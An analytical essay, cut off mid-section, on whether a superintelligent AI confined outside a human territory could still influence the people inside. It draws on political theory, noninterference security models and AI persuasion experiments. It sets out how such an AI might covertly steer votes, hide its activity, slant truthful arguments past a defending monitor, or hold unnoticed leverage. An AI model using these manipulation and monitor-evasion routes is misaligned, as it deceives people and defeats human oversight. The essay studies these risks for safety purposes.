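# How an AI Could Influence People in a Territory It Never Enters

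## The idea of an AI that stays out of human territory

Territorial separation is a proposed settlement between humanity and an AI far more capable than people. The AI keeps its machines and agents (programs that act on their own) out of an area reserved for humans and lets humans verify this. People run their own affairs there.

An AI that wanted people to believe its promises might promise to stay away rather than to be kind, mostly because people can check a promise about location. Inspectors can search a valley for data centres, watch a border for robots and measure how much electricity a building draws. They have no comparable way to establish that a machine much cleverer than they are means them well, since it could give reassuring answers whether or not they were true.

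An AI's offer to stay out of human territory matters most if humans have little else to rely on. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans and AI as two parties who divide a stock of resources. In the model, if the AI does not care about people, they stay as well off as before only while it depends on something they supply, or while they can do it damage that is large relative to what it can produce. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that this leverage weakens as AI grows more capable. If it does, human welfare comes to depend on the AI's goals, which are what inspectors are worst at inspecting. A border offers less of a way around this problem than it seems to, because messages, goods, rivers and power lines cross borders. An AI could keep its promise to stay out and still change a great deal on the other side.

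### Dividing the land

The idea is older than today's AI systems. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, reserved Earth for ordinary humans and sent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, into space to grow as it liked. People who wanted to expand their bodies or minds past set limits would have to give up their legal standing as humans, and with it the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to start a homestead elsewhere. Capable robots would remain on Earth as servants, with laws built into their software, so the border would keep out only the machines that were free to grow without limit. Companies would still do business across it. Their research divisions in space would send product designs to Earth and receive market feedback. On Earth, their AIs would compete for customers by building ever more detailed models of human psychology, and would steer people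 with small cues "like adults redirecting toddlers."

*Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), describes twelve possible futures. In one, which he calls a libertarian utopia, humans and superintelligent machines coexist because everyone respects private property. The land is divided into three kinds of zone. Machine zones contain robot-run factories and computing facilities and no biological life. In mixed zones, humans live among robots and various hybrids. Human-only zones ban technologically enhanced organisms and machines with general intelligence at or above human level. A popular summary, *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), mentions the property rights in one line but leaves out the zones.

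No treaty created the human-only zones. Groups of people banded together early on and forbade the sale of property to non-humans, and the AIs, whose only law is the protection of property, left them alone. Life there resembles the present, with much less poverty and cures for most diseases. Tegmark describes the zones' economy as "rather decoupled" from that of the machines, whose presence elsewhere makes little difference beyond the occasional useful technology that people can understand and copy. (Another of his futures also splits Earth into sectors, for pleasure, piety, learning and so on. There a single AI rules every sector, so people get a choice of surroundings and no separation at all.)

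Tegmark doubts that the arrangement would last. He asks why machines that need nothing from humans should go on respecting human property. The economist Robin Hanson, whose argument Mohseni summarises, had offered an answer in 2009. He argued that the important thing is a law that all parties accept, under which humans could live on income from what they own. But Tegmark also describes a failure in which the machines break no law. They could entice people in the human-only zones to campaign for a change in the rule on land sales. He notes that even a committed opponent of technology might sell some land to save a sick child. Here, no machine crosses the boundary until the people inside have voted to let it. This thought experiment doesn't prove anything about how persuasive an AI would be, but it shows that a ban on entry can depend on opinions that outsiders are free to influence.

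### The argument that the two economies would drift apart

mkualquiera, a pseudonymous writer on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued in 2025 that separation might come about without any law, because human and AI economies would pull apart by themselves.

mkualquiera describes an economy as a set of regions joined by flows of goods, money and information. Some upheavals draw these flows toward themselves and leave the surrounding regions cut off like islands, and mkualquiera expects superintelligence to do the same. Value that went into its economy would seldom come back in a form that people in human markets could recognise. Its dealings would be too complex for people to follow and too fast for them to join, while capital and computing power kept moving toward it. The AI would also come to want things people have no use for. mkualquiera gives these things nonsense names such as "hyperwaffles",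 arguing that we could understand them no better than a medieval peasant could understand blockchain mining.

The machines would then move to wherever computing is easiest, such as orbit, the deep ocean or asteroids. People would still need food, care and company, and would keep trading with one another for them. After enough generations, people would give the episode only a short chapter in their histories, and it might seem to them that superintelligence had never happened.

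On this view, the danger lies in preventing the split. A government that forced an AI to stay inside the human economy would make it compete for resources people need, and would leave critical infrastructure dependent on a system whose interests lay elsewhere. mkualquiera therefore recommends building supply chains for essentials that don't depend on AI and preserving human skill in critical fields. mkualquiera also acknowledges that the transition would be extremely dangerous, that nothing guarantees humanity would survive it, and that no practical benefit justifies building a superintelligence on purpose.

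Commenters questioned whether such an AI would leave humans the resources they need. One observed that in the post, value flows to the AI and never returns. If the AI also wants things that people use, such as metals or energy, it would take those too and leave humans poorer, which is hardly the kind of isolation they would welcome. Another asked why a young superintelligence would not block out the sun for some years to power its computers before learning to do without Earth.

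mkualquiera conceded that a one-way flow of shared resources would amount to competition, and gave reasons for thinking it unlikely. Space holds far more material than Earth. Greater intelligence tends to bring different wants. Making a substitute would probably take less energy than fighting over existing supplies. Humans could also give up contested materials, for instance by building aircraft from wood composites instead of aluminium. The author then named the conditions under which the model fails: the AI runs short of resources early on, some irreplaceable resource exists only in human areas, or the AI's goals specifically require what humans value.

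A commenter argued that Earth's materials are the easiest to reach for a machine that starts on Earth. The author replied that Earth makes up only 0.0003% of the solar system's mass and energy, so humans need only make it slightly harder to take apart than everything else. The figure is correct but makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the Sun accounts for more than 99% of that mass and nobody can mine it the way they mine rock. Abundance in space gives an AI a good reason to leave Earth alone once it has moved out, but a much weaker one in the early period, when a superintelligence would still be drawing on Earth's land and power. Any agreement to separate would have to begin in that early period.

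In Mohseni's model, people who hold a share *x* of all resources receive a payoff of 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, people hold everything (*x* = 1) and *s* equals 1, so their payoff is about 0.63. If AI technology raises *s* to 10, they can reach the same payoff with a tenth of the resources. Mohseni does not model a border, but the formula implies that if no technology crosses one, *s* stays at 1 and people become worse off with every resource they give up. With half the total, their payoff is about 0.39.

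A sealed border therefore leaves people no worse off only if the AI lives on resources they were not using, as mkualquiera expects it would in space. Otherwise, people will want something from the other side to make up for the loss, and some of the pressure to open the border will come from them.

Neither author seals off the human territory. Tegmark's human-only zones let in useful technologies. mkualquiera thinks the AI could provide cures for diseases using almost none of its resources, and might help in emergencies to keep desperate humans from attacking it. The author also expects the AI to monitor human activity, mainly to check that people respect the boundary. That monitoring would not help humans verify the AI's promise. The post does call for monitoring systems to track the separation, but doesn't specify what they would measure.

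### No entry, no leverage, no influence

"We will stay out" can mean at least three things, and a negotiator would need to know which one was on offer.

In the plainest sense, an AI stays out of human territory if its machines and agents remain outside the reserved area. Tegmark's human-only zones come close to this sense, which is the one that suits inspectors, because they can look for hardware and trace who controls it.

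No leverage asks for more. It means that the AI cannot impose a loss on people by withdrawing something they rely on. Suppose a town inside the border gets its insulin from an automated factory outside. No machine has come in, and the factory may never miss a delivery. The townspeople still know what would happen if it did, and they will weigh that before they do anything its operator dislikes. (Mohseni uses the word more broadly, so that it also covers damage one side can do to the other.)

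A treaty signed under such conditions can be peaceful and still be a bad one. Mohseni points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. For humans facing an AI that could take their land or energy, that may be less than they had before AI existed. They could sign willingly because the alternative was worse, and still end up poorer than if they had never met the AI. Barnett, whom Mohseni cites for the opposing view, argued in 2024 that an AI with no need of humans also has less reason to harm them. That may be so, but it is a prediction about the AI's conduct, and people inside the border would want to know what would protect them if it is wrong.

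The strictest meaning is that the AI has no influence on people inside the territory, so nothing they believe, choose or undergo would be different if it had acted otherwise. Defining this precisely takes some theory, but two more of Tegmark's futures show how much stricter it is than the other meanings. In one, people build a "gatekeeper" AI to interfere only as much as it must to stop anyone creating a rival superintelligence. It might start by spreading ideas in praise of human self-determination. If researchers persisted, it would try to discourage them, then distract them, then sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their memories. The first step needs no leverage, because nobody depends on those ideas for survival, and it needs no machine inside the territory, provided the ideas can get in.

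The other future has a "protector god," an AI that arranges events for human benefit and hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Those people would describe their world much as mkualquiera's distant descendants describe theirs, as a place where superintelligence seems never to have happened. People therefore can't tell from an AI's apparent absence whether it has left, as it has in the descendants' world, or is managing everything.

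An AI can also break the the simplest promise, not to enter, while keeping the stricter ones. If its forgotten sensor sits in a field, switched off and relied on by nobody, the AI has broken the promise not to enter but has done nothing else. An AI may also hold leverage for years without using it and without anyone noticing. It has not yet influenced anybody, so inspectors who looked only for effects would miss the leverage.

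### Four channels across a border

An AI that stays out of human territory could still affect the people there, mainly through four routes. Communication carries words, sounds and pictures, as when someone near a border listens to a radio station in the next country. Trade carries what one side sells to the other, such as a phone assembled abroad. Resource flows carry things that arrive without a sale, such as river water that starts in one country and irrigates fields in another. Shared infrastructure is equipment that both sides use, such as a power grid spanning two countries, where a fault on one side can cause a blackout on the other.

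Messages, goods, resource flows and infrastructure all appear in the published versions of separation, usually in passing. Moravec's product designs arrive as messages and end up as goods in shops. The campaign to allow land sales in Tegmark's zones needs only communication. The commenter's blocked sunlight is an interrupted resource flow, and the AI-dependent critical systems that mkualquiera warns about are infrastructure.

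The people inside have more say over some routes than others. At least in principle, they can refuse an import or switch off a radio, but they cannot refuse a dam upstream on their river, and leaving a shared grid takes years of preparation and equipment of their own.

AI already uses the first of these routes on a very large scale, with hundreds of millions of people using AI systems every week as of December 2026. The systems are also becoming more capable. The evaluation group METR has found that the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, has been growing quickly. Evidence about how AI conversation affects people comes from systems that already exist. But no AI yet holds territory or controls a river, so evidence about trade, water and power grids comes from dealings among humans, and applying it to a superintelligence is extrapolation.

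## Theory: what it would mean for an AI to have no influence

A treaty promising that an AI will have no influence on people inside a border would need a definition of influence that inspectors could test. Negotiators could borrow from three fields. Political scientists ask whether an outcome would have differed if someone had acted differently. Computer scientists ask whether deleting one user's inputs would change what another user sees. Information theorists measure how much information a channel can carry.

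### Would the outcome have been different?

On the causal definition, an AI has no influence on an outcome *Y* if the probability of each possible value of *Y* is the same whatever the AI does. *Y* might be the number of people in a valley who vote to allow land sales to outsiders. If *a* and *b* are any two actions open to the AI, the definition requires that

P(*Y* if the AI does *a*) = P(*Y* if the AI does *b*).

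It compares probabilities because votes go up and down for many reasons that have nothing to do with the AI.

The political scientist Robert Dahl had already applied this idea to people in *The Concept of Power* (1957), with a measure of one person's power over another. He took the probability that someone responds in a certain way if another person does something, and subtracted the probability of that response if the other person doesn't. Suppose the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for it on television, and a 0.1 chance otherwise. The president's power over that vote, by that means, is 0.3. If the difference were zero, the appeal would give the president no power over the vote. The figure can also be negative if a request makes the response less likely, as when a son goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn. The measure ignores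 intentions, which suits a treaty because an AI could change a vote without trying to.

Whether an AI counts as having no influence depends heavily on which outcome the negotiators choose. Suppose an AI's messages lead 1,000 voters to switch from yes to no and another 1,000 to switch from no to yes. The totals stay the same, so the AI has not influenced the result, although it has changed how 2,000 people voted. A treaty that covered only election results would permit this.

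"Whatever the AI does" also sets a very strict test. An AI that could block out the sun would fail it even if it never did so, because blocking out the sun would change almost everything in the valley. Negotiators could respond by comparing only the actions that the treaty allows. The promise would then be that nothing the AI does while obeying the treaty will make any difference to the people inside. That promise is coherent, but it doesn't cover what the AI could do by breaking the treaty.

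### The baseline problem

The strict causal definition needs no baseline, because it compares every action with every other. But an AI that sells people anything useful will not meet it. People will then want to know how large the influence is and whether it helps or harms them, and to work that out they have to choose a baseline.

Suppose a disease killed 100 people a year in the valley before AI existed. An AI starts sending medicine, deaths fall to 60, and the valley closes its own drug factory. Some years later the AI halves its shipments and deaths rise to 80. The AI is now preventing 20 deaths a year compared with life before AI, but causing 20 compared with the year before the cut. If it stopped sending medicine, deaths would reach 130 because the valley no longer makes any, so compared with sending nothing, the AI is preventing 50. All three figures are correct, but the AI and the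 valley would cite different ones.

Every baseline has problems. Nobody can observe a world in which the AI never existed, and guesses about it get worse every year, since the valley might have found a cure by itself. Inspectors could record how people lived on the day of signing, but a treaty that used this baseline would reward an AI for persuading people early, because whatever it had talked them into by then would count as normal. A comparison with an AI that does nothing isn't neutral either, because doing nothing includes letting the medicine run out.

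Dahl ran into this difficulty with much better records than inspectors are likely to have. He and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on Senate votes from 1946 to 1954. His definition of influence required comparing what the Senate did when a senator worked for a bill with what it did when that senator did nothing. But the records showed only votes for and against, and nobody had kept a systematic account of what senators did beforehand. The researchers therefore compared the bills each senator voted for with the bills that senator voted against. By this method, a senator who influenced no one but always guessed how the majority would vote would have ranked at the top, which Dahl called the problem of the chameleon.

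An AI that was good at predicting people would pose the same problem for inspectors. Suppose it always builds an extra warehouse a month before a town votes to import more. It may have swayed the vote, or it may just have seen it coming. Dahl's test of who acted first can't settle this. Influence has to come before its effect, but a good forecaster also acts first. Inspectors could get around the problem by choosing at random which towns receive a message from the AI. If those towns then voted differently from the others by more than chance would produce, forecasting could not explain the difference. The method works only for small actions that the AI repeats many times, since nobody would agree to choose at random which towns to flood.

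### Deleting the AI's inputs

Computer science already has a definition of no influence that can serve as a baseline. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined a condition called noninterference to state exactly what a secure system must prevent, such as a user without clearance learning what users with clearance are doing.

They describe a system as a machine that several people use. Users enter commands, each command may change the machine's internal state, and each user sees some output that depends on that state. If *w* is a sequence of commands from all the users, P<sub>G</sub>(*w*) is the same sequence with every command from a group *G* deleted. Group *G* does not interfere with a second group if, for every possible *w*, everyone in the second group sees the same output whether the machine runs *w* or P<sub>G</sub>(*w*) from the same starting state.

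Suppose the AI is *G*, the townspeople are the second group, and the town has an electronic notice board. The AI submits a notice, and then the baker submits the price of bread. If the AI's notice appears on the board, the AI interferes. Now suppose a clerk throws the AI's notice away, but the board numbers notices in order of submission, so the baker's notice is number 2 instead of number 1. The AI still interferes, although none of its words got through, because the definition covers side effects that a censor reading messages would miss.

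Goguen and Meseguer intended their approach to cover systems run entirely by hand as well as computers, so in principle an inspector could apply it to a border post that uses paper forms. *Noninterference*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, explains that the definition assumes the system starts with no sensitive information, information enters only through commands, and users learn only from the outputs. The slides describe the definition as elegant but note that it may be difficult to apply to real systems.

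None of these assumptions would hold in a human territory. People would start out remembering what the AI told them before the treaty, and they would also look at the river and talk to each other over dinner. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that users can get information outside the system, and their model excludes whatever users might infer from information they are allowed to have. John McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, found that handling causes properly in such models is "very tricky" and requires treating programs as inputs too. In a town whose phones run software written by the AI, that software would therefore have to count as an input. If an inspector deleted this year's messages from the AI but left its software running, much of its influence would remain.

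The definition has a larger gap when people pass messages on. Suppose the AI may write to a trader, and the trader may post on the town's notice board. The AI persuades the trader that land sales should be legal, and the trader posts the argument. Under the definition, the inspector deletes the AI's letter but keeps the trader's post. The townspeople see the same board with or without the letter, so the AI counts as not interfering with them, even though the argument came from the AI. Closing this gap would require noninterference with the trader as well, and with anyone else who can talk to someone in the town.

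It also matters whether inspectors check one history or all possible ones. Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam above the town and has never touched them. An inspector who deletes the AI's commands from last year's records will find that the town would have received exactly the same water, and might conclude that the AI has no influence. But the full definition of noninterference covers every possible sequence of commands, including one that opens the gates, so the AI fails. The test therefore catches influence that an AI has but hasn't used. To show that a system passes, however, someone has to prove it from a specification of the system, and nobody has one for a valley full of people. According to SRI, the institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, the theory has served well in military computer security, where engineers can specify what they build.

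### Why bits do not measure effects

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A sender who can transmit *n* bits can choose among 2<sup>*n*</sup> messages. If a channel carries zero bits from the AI, nothing the AI does changes what people receive through it, so the bit count agrees with the causal definition. If the channel carries more than zero bits, the number of bits is a poor guide to the size of the influence.

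Suppose the people inside the border let the AI answer one yes-or-no question a day. That comes to at most 365 bits a year, or about 46 bytes, which is enough to store one short sentence. But if the operators of a dam ask whether to open the gates, and they have agreed to follow the answer, a single bit decides whether the town below is flooded. A film takes up billions of bits and may not change anyone's mind. An inspector who counts bits can learn how many alternatives the sender can choose among, but not how much their consequences differ.

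A limit on bits still has some use. People write the questions, so the AI can only choose between courses of action that they have already thought of, and it has no room for a long argument. Researchers can measure in experiments how much such limits weaken persuasion. The main danger remains in the questions and in what people have agreed to do with the answers. A treaty that relied on such a limit would also need a rule about which decisions people may hand over to the AI.

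Inspectors would also have to count silence and timing as signals. If the AI may decline to answer, it has three signals to choose from each day, which raises the yearly maximum from 365 bits to about 579. If it must answer but may choose the hour, it has 48 possible signals a day, and the maximum is over 2,000 bits. Releasing every answer at noon, and substituting a fixed answer whenever the AI gives none, would bring the maximum back to 365 bits.

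### Influence without any message

In the town that gets its insulin from an AI's factory outside the border, the council is considering a new tax on trade with the AI. A councillor points out where the insulin comes from, and the council drops the idea. The AI has sent no message and missed no delivery, and it may not know the meeting took place.

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this kind of influence in the 1930s and called it the rule of anticipated reactions. In one of his examples, Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, had remarked that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. The remark implied that the public had little influence. Friedrich disagreed because officials considered almost daily how Parliament and the public would react, and by guessing correctly they avoided having to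 back down. His rule is that someone who has forced even one reversal has probably influenced many other decisions that never had to be reversed.

A long record without confrontations is hard for inspectors to interpret. It might mean that people inside the border are independent, or that they have learned what not to try. Friedrich gives inspectors something to look for, a past case in which people defied the AI and then gave way. But people who already know what a superintelligence can do may hold back without ever having defied it.

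Dahl's account has to be stretched to cover the council. He requires some connection between the two parties, and the factory provides one. But he also regards the resources behind someone's power as inert until that person exploits them, for instance with a threat or a promise, and the AI has made neither. *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power* (2015) reads him more generously, arguing that his concept does not require compulsion and allows power to be indirect and long-term. On that reading, the relevant action might be the AI's decision, years earlier, to build the factory. Without the factory, the council might have passed the tax. This is influence in the causal sense, provided that inspectors choose a baseline from before that decision.

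In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person can lose freedom without anyone acting against them. He starts from Isaiah Berlin's picture of freedom as open doors, in which a person is free if nobody shuts any of the doors, including those the person doesn't want to use. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut the doors at any time but leaves them open. The person can still walk through any door, but only because the doorkeeper allows it, and Pettit calls this domination.

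Domination is broader than leverage. An AI has leverage over the town because it could withhold insulin. Even without the factory, it would dominate the town if it could invade and take over whenever it wanted. Domination also differs from influence because it can exist without anyone noticing it or changing their behaviour. Friedrich's rule suggests that influence will follow once people notice.

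### Could a treaty remove domination?

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applied Pettit's idea to superintelligence. He concluded that an AI that could interfere in human lives whenever it chose would dominate people even if it were kind, just as the pets of kind owners are still pets. He expects that people would try to please it and would struggle to make plans while worrying about how it might respond. He argues that citizens can live freely under a powerful government because they can overthrow it as a last resort, but that they could not overthrow a superintelligence.

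A treaty could remove some of the AI's power over people. If the town built its own insulin plant, the councillor's argument would lose its force. Economists have a formula for how much leverage one side has in such a relationship, based on what each would lose if trade stopped. A treaty could also move the AI's machines farther away to give people more warning of an attack. But a clause forbidding attack is a promise the AI could break, because it removes the AI's permission to interfere but not its ability. Sparrow considers an AI whose design makes it incapable of wanting to harm people, but doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

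Some philosophers worry that this view makes domination too common. Any group of people could gang up on any individual, so if the mere ability to interfere counts as domination, everyone is always dominated and there is little point in complaining. *Domination* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses this as the problem of "cheap domination." One reply is that unorganised people don't count as dominating anyone. A class of students could drive out their professor if they all acted together, but no single student has reason to expect the others to join in. This reply doesn't apply to an AI that could interfere without waiting for others to join in.

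*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) raises a different objection. Many philosophers conceive of a God who could also interfere in human lives at will and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who hopes that such a God exists must therefore reject some step in Sparrow's argument, and perhaps being dominated by something good is not so bad. I find this less reassuring for a treaty than it may be for theology. God's goodness, on the conception Luck discusses, follows from God's other attributes, but an AI's goodness would have to be established by evidence, and people want a border because they don't have that evidence.

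No treaty, then, could remove domination by an AI that people cannot stop. But domination comes in degrees, so a treaty could still help by reducing the number of ways the AI can hurt people without an open attack.

### Protecting how people make up their minds

If people can't prevent every influence, they might try to protect the outcomes they care about most. In 2021, for example, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed protecting deliberation, by which he meant people thinking about what they want, learning about the world and settling their disagreements. He worried about competition, including business, political campaigns, advertising and war, because it pushes people to adopt whatever ideas and habits help them win. He feared that AI would make this pressure much stronger.

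One solution would be for everyone to stop competing until they had finished thinking. Christiano considered this very hard to achieve, since it would mean halting any economic development that might give someone an advantage later. He suggested separating thinking from competing instead. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, would each have a faithful AI compete for them. The AIs would earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owners safe. Alice and Bob could meanwhile take their time thinking, and later tell their AIs what to do with whatever the AIs had gained. If the AIs did their job well, the conclusions Alice and Bob reached would hardly depend on what had happened in the competition.

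In terms of the causal definition, Christiano picks one outcome, the conclusions people reach about what they want, and tries to make it independent of the struggle outside. Unlike territorial separation, his plan relies on AIs that are loyal to particular people. Under a territorial treaty, the AI is the other party, and nobody has established that it is loyal to anyone.

Christiano admitted that persuasion fits neither of his categories. People need to talk to one another to think well. They learn from others' experience, and judging a view fairly includes hearing a good argument from someone who believes it. But these conversations also let each side mislead the other by leaving things out or playing on fears. He did not think making AIs faithful to their owners would solve this. Alice and Bob could separate and think on their own for a long time, but then they would not really learn from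 each other, and they might find it hard to come back together because either could have turned hostile in the meantime.

Wei Dai raised a more basic doubt, that people may reason as well as they do only because competition has forced them to. In Dai's account, European Enlightenment habits of thought spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Without such pressure, standards of reasoning might drift as fashions in clothing do, and nobody knows how to stop them from getting worse. Dai thought humanity could easily lose more than half of its future's potential value through bad deliberation. Christiano guessed the loss would be about 20%, half of it from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid.

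These numbers are guesses, and Dai conceded having no direct evidence that a society's reasoning can decline permanently. Christiano shared part of the worry because he thought competition provides a useful check on foolish ideas. If Dai is right, sealing a human territory's border against all outside argument could leave its people worse at thinking. They would then have reason to want some of the AI's influence, provided they could tell good influence from bad.

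### Recognising manipulation

Dai doubted that they could. In another exchange, Dai asked Christiano to imagine that an attacker had told an AI to befriend him over a long period and persuade him to adopt some ideology, while making every message look like ordinary conversation. Christiano expected that his own AI would screen his messages, but it would need a way to tell this campaign from a sincere discussion about ethics.

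Christiano answered that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. Suppose the attacker's AI writes many possible messages, predicts how he would respond to each and sends the one it expects to work best. A defending AI of equal ability can make the same predictions, so it can see what the message is likely to do and warn him.

Christiano also gave a more formal version. Let *X* be the conclusion that a person would reach after thinking under ideal conditions, and let *X*′ be the conclusion that the person actually reaches. The defending AI tries to estimate *X*, knowing *X*′ and what message the attacker sent. If the defender knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't predict which way the message will move the defender's estimate, because the defender will already have corrected for any predictable push. The person may still be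 fooled, but the defender's estimate of *X* stays safe. This helps only if the defender acts on that estimate rather than on what the person now tells it. Christiano acknowledged that nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation to use for *X*.

The case is harder when the attacker sends only things that a sincere person might have said. Suppose someone could score each statement by how far it pushes a listener toward a certain belief, and sincere statements averaged zero, with a standard deviation of one. An attacker who thinks of two such statements each time and sends the more persuasive one will average about 0.56. Over 50 statements, a sincere speaker would seldom average more than 0.28, so the defender would notice the slant. But the defender has to know that sincere statements average zero, so the baseline problem recurs within a single conversation. If the belief is true and the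 good arguments favour it, a sincere speaker might average 0.56 too. Christiano recognised this difficulty. The defender never sees the statements that the attacker chose not to send, and so may be unable to tell a slanted conversation from an honest one about a question that has a clear answer.

Dai suggested that a defender might instead flag anything a person would not normally be expected to say. But Dai noted that people change their minds for good reasons, and that such a filter would treat every unexpected change as a sign of attack. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters let through. If the filters were wrong, people would find it hard to work together to fix them, because each proposal to change a filter might itself look like manipulation.

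As Christiano said, all of this assumes that the defender is about as capable as the attacker. Human inspectors would be far less capable than a superintelligence. They could not predict the effects of its messages as well as it could, so by his argument they could not expect to pick out the manipulative ones by reading them. They could ask another AI to read the messages, but it would have to be nearly as capable as the first, and they would need a reason to trust it.

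Weaker inspectors don't need to understand messages to control how many come in, who receives them and how long people must wait before acting on them. They can also send a message to only some towns and compare what happens. If the towns that received a pamphlet then voted differently, the inspectors would know it had affected the vote, but they would still have to find out whether it had informed people or fooled them.

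## Controlled experiments: what conversation alone can change

Inspectors could compare towns that received an AI's pamphlet with towns that didn't, and researchers already test live AI conversations on individuals in the same way. The AI in these experiments has no leverage over the participants, because it supplies nothing they need and usually talks to each of them only once or a few times. Any change in what they think or do therefore comes from what the AI says.

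### How the experiments work

Most of the studies follow the same plan. Paid participants rate how far they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchange text messages with an AI instructed to argue for the statement, and afterwards they rate it again. A randomly chosen group chats with an AI about a neutral subject instead. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

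If the first group ends at 62 and the second at 50, the effect is 12 percentage points (pp). Everyone might have moved by 12 points, or a quarter of them might have moved by 48 while the rest stayed where they were, so a 12 pp effect doesn't mean that 12% of people changed sides.

Random assignment solves Dahl's chameleon problem. As a baseline, the neutral chat shows only what people would have thought if the AI had talked to them about something else that afternoon, not what they would think in a world without AI.

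### A conversation or a leaflet

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind, which tested 19 AI models on 707 political positions with 76,977 adults in the UK. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants only read a 200-word message written by AI. The message had an effect of 6.1 pp when it was generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a conversation with the same model had an effect 2.9 pp larger. With GPT-4.5, the message had an effect of 6.9 pp, and conversation added 3.6 pp. A treaty that banned AI chat but allowed printed AI messages across the border might therefore leave about two-thirds of the immediate effect in place.

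Keeping residents' personal details from the AI would not help much either. Knowing things such as a participant's existing opinions, age or party made models less than half a percentage point more persuasive on average. Larger models tended to be more persuasive, by about 1.6 pp for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, but one with only 8 billion parameters still moved people by about 6 pp. A model that size can run on a good laptop, so inspectors who searched a valley only for data centres would miss it.

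They might instead require the AI to tell the truth. But Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the claims in their conversations as accurate, so such a rule would still allow most of what the AI used to persuade people. Instructing one model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, points out in Waldron (2026), *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, that an argument built on accurate claims can still deceive people by what it omits, as in the slanted conversation that worried Christiano.

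Opinions about well-known politicians seem harder to shift than opinions about policies. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots campaign for candidates in three national elections. The American experiment had more than 2,300 participants. According to Waldron, about two months before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

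Science News reports in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the American conversations lasted roughly six minutes and had little effect on people who already agreed with the chatbot. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later. They estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than 1 percentage point. Comparing the two effects can overstate the chatbots' power, because theirs was measured in candidate ratings rather than vote choices, and someone who rates Harris at 14 instead of 10 will still vote for Trump.

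By contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear benefit from conversation in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In May 2024, they had GPT-4 try to change the views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on school teaching. Participants read a general message, read a message tailored to them, had a six-turn debate with the AI, or had a six-turn interview in which it encouraged them to find their own reasons to change position. The typical effect was 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the general message, and the interviews were often the least effective.

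The two teams roughly agree about tailoring, and they may disagree less about conversation than it seems. Argyle and colleagues' messages had only about half the effect of the British ones. If conversation multiplies the effect of a message by about 1.4 or 1.5, as it did in Britain, it would have added only 1 to 2 percentage points in their study. They calculated that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they should have noticed a gain of 3 points like the one in the British experiments, but they could easily have missed a gain of 1 to 1.5 points.

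The conversations also differed. In the American study, they lasted a few minutes at most and made largely the same arguments as the single messages, while the interviews supplied no new information. In the British experiments, the AI was most persuasive when it made the most factual claims. Perhaps a conversation is more persuasive than a single message only if the AI uses it to give people more information. That would fit both sets of results, though neither team tested it directly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between single messages and conversations, but it included only eight studies of single messages and four of conversations, and it measured how AI compared with human persuaders.

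### From opinions to actions

A campaign to open a human territory would need people to sign petitions and vote, as well as agree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people would sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the UK.

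In the first experiment, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. It also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by about 8 pence per person. The second experiment tried other ways of persuading people and raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

The researchers found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. With so few versions to compare, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But they also found that the AI changed opinions mostly among people who disagreed with the petition, while it gained signatures mostly among people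 who already sympathised.

An AI trying to end the ban on land sales in Tegmark's human-only zones might not have to change anyone's mind. It could look for residents who already disliked the ban and get them to act. Inspectors who relied on opinion surveys might see almost no change, even while many residents signed a petition for land sales.

An AI that trades with people could also influence what they buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored product after a chatbot had tried to persuade them, compared with about 22% when sponsored products simply appeared in search results. Participants the chatbot had steered valued their choices at least as highly as those who had chosen without persuasion. The steered participants would have had no reason to complain, so inspectors could not rely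 on complaints to reveal this influence.

### AI against expert persuaders

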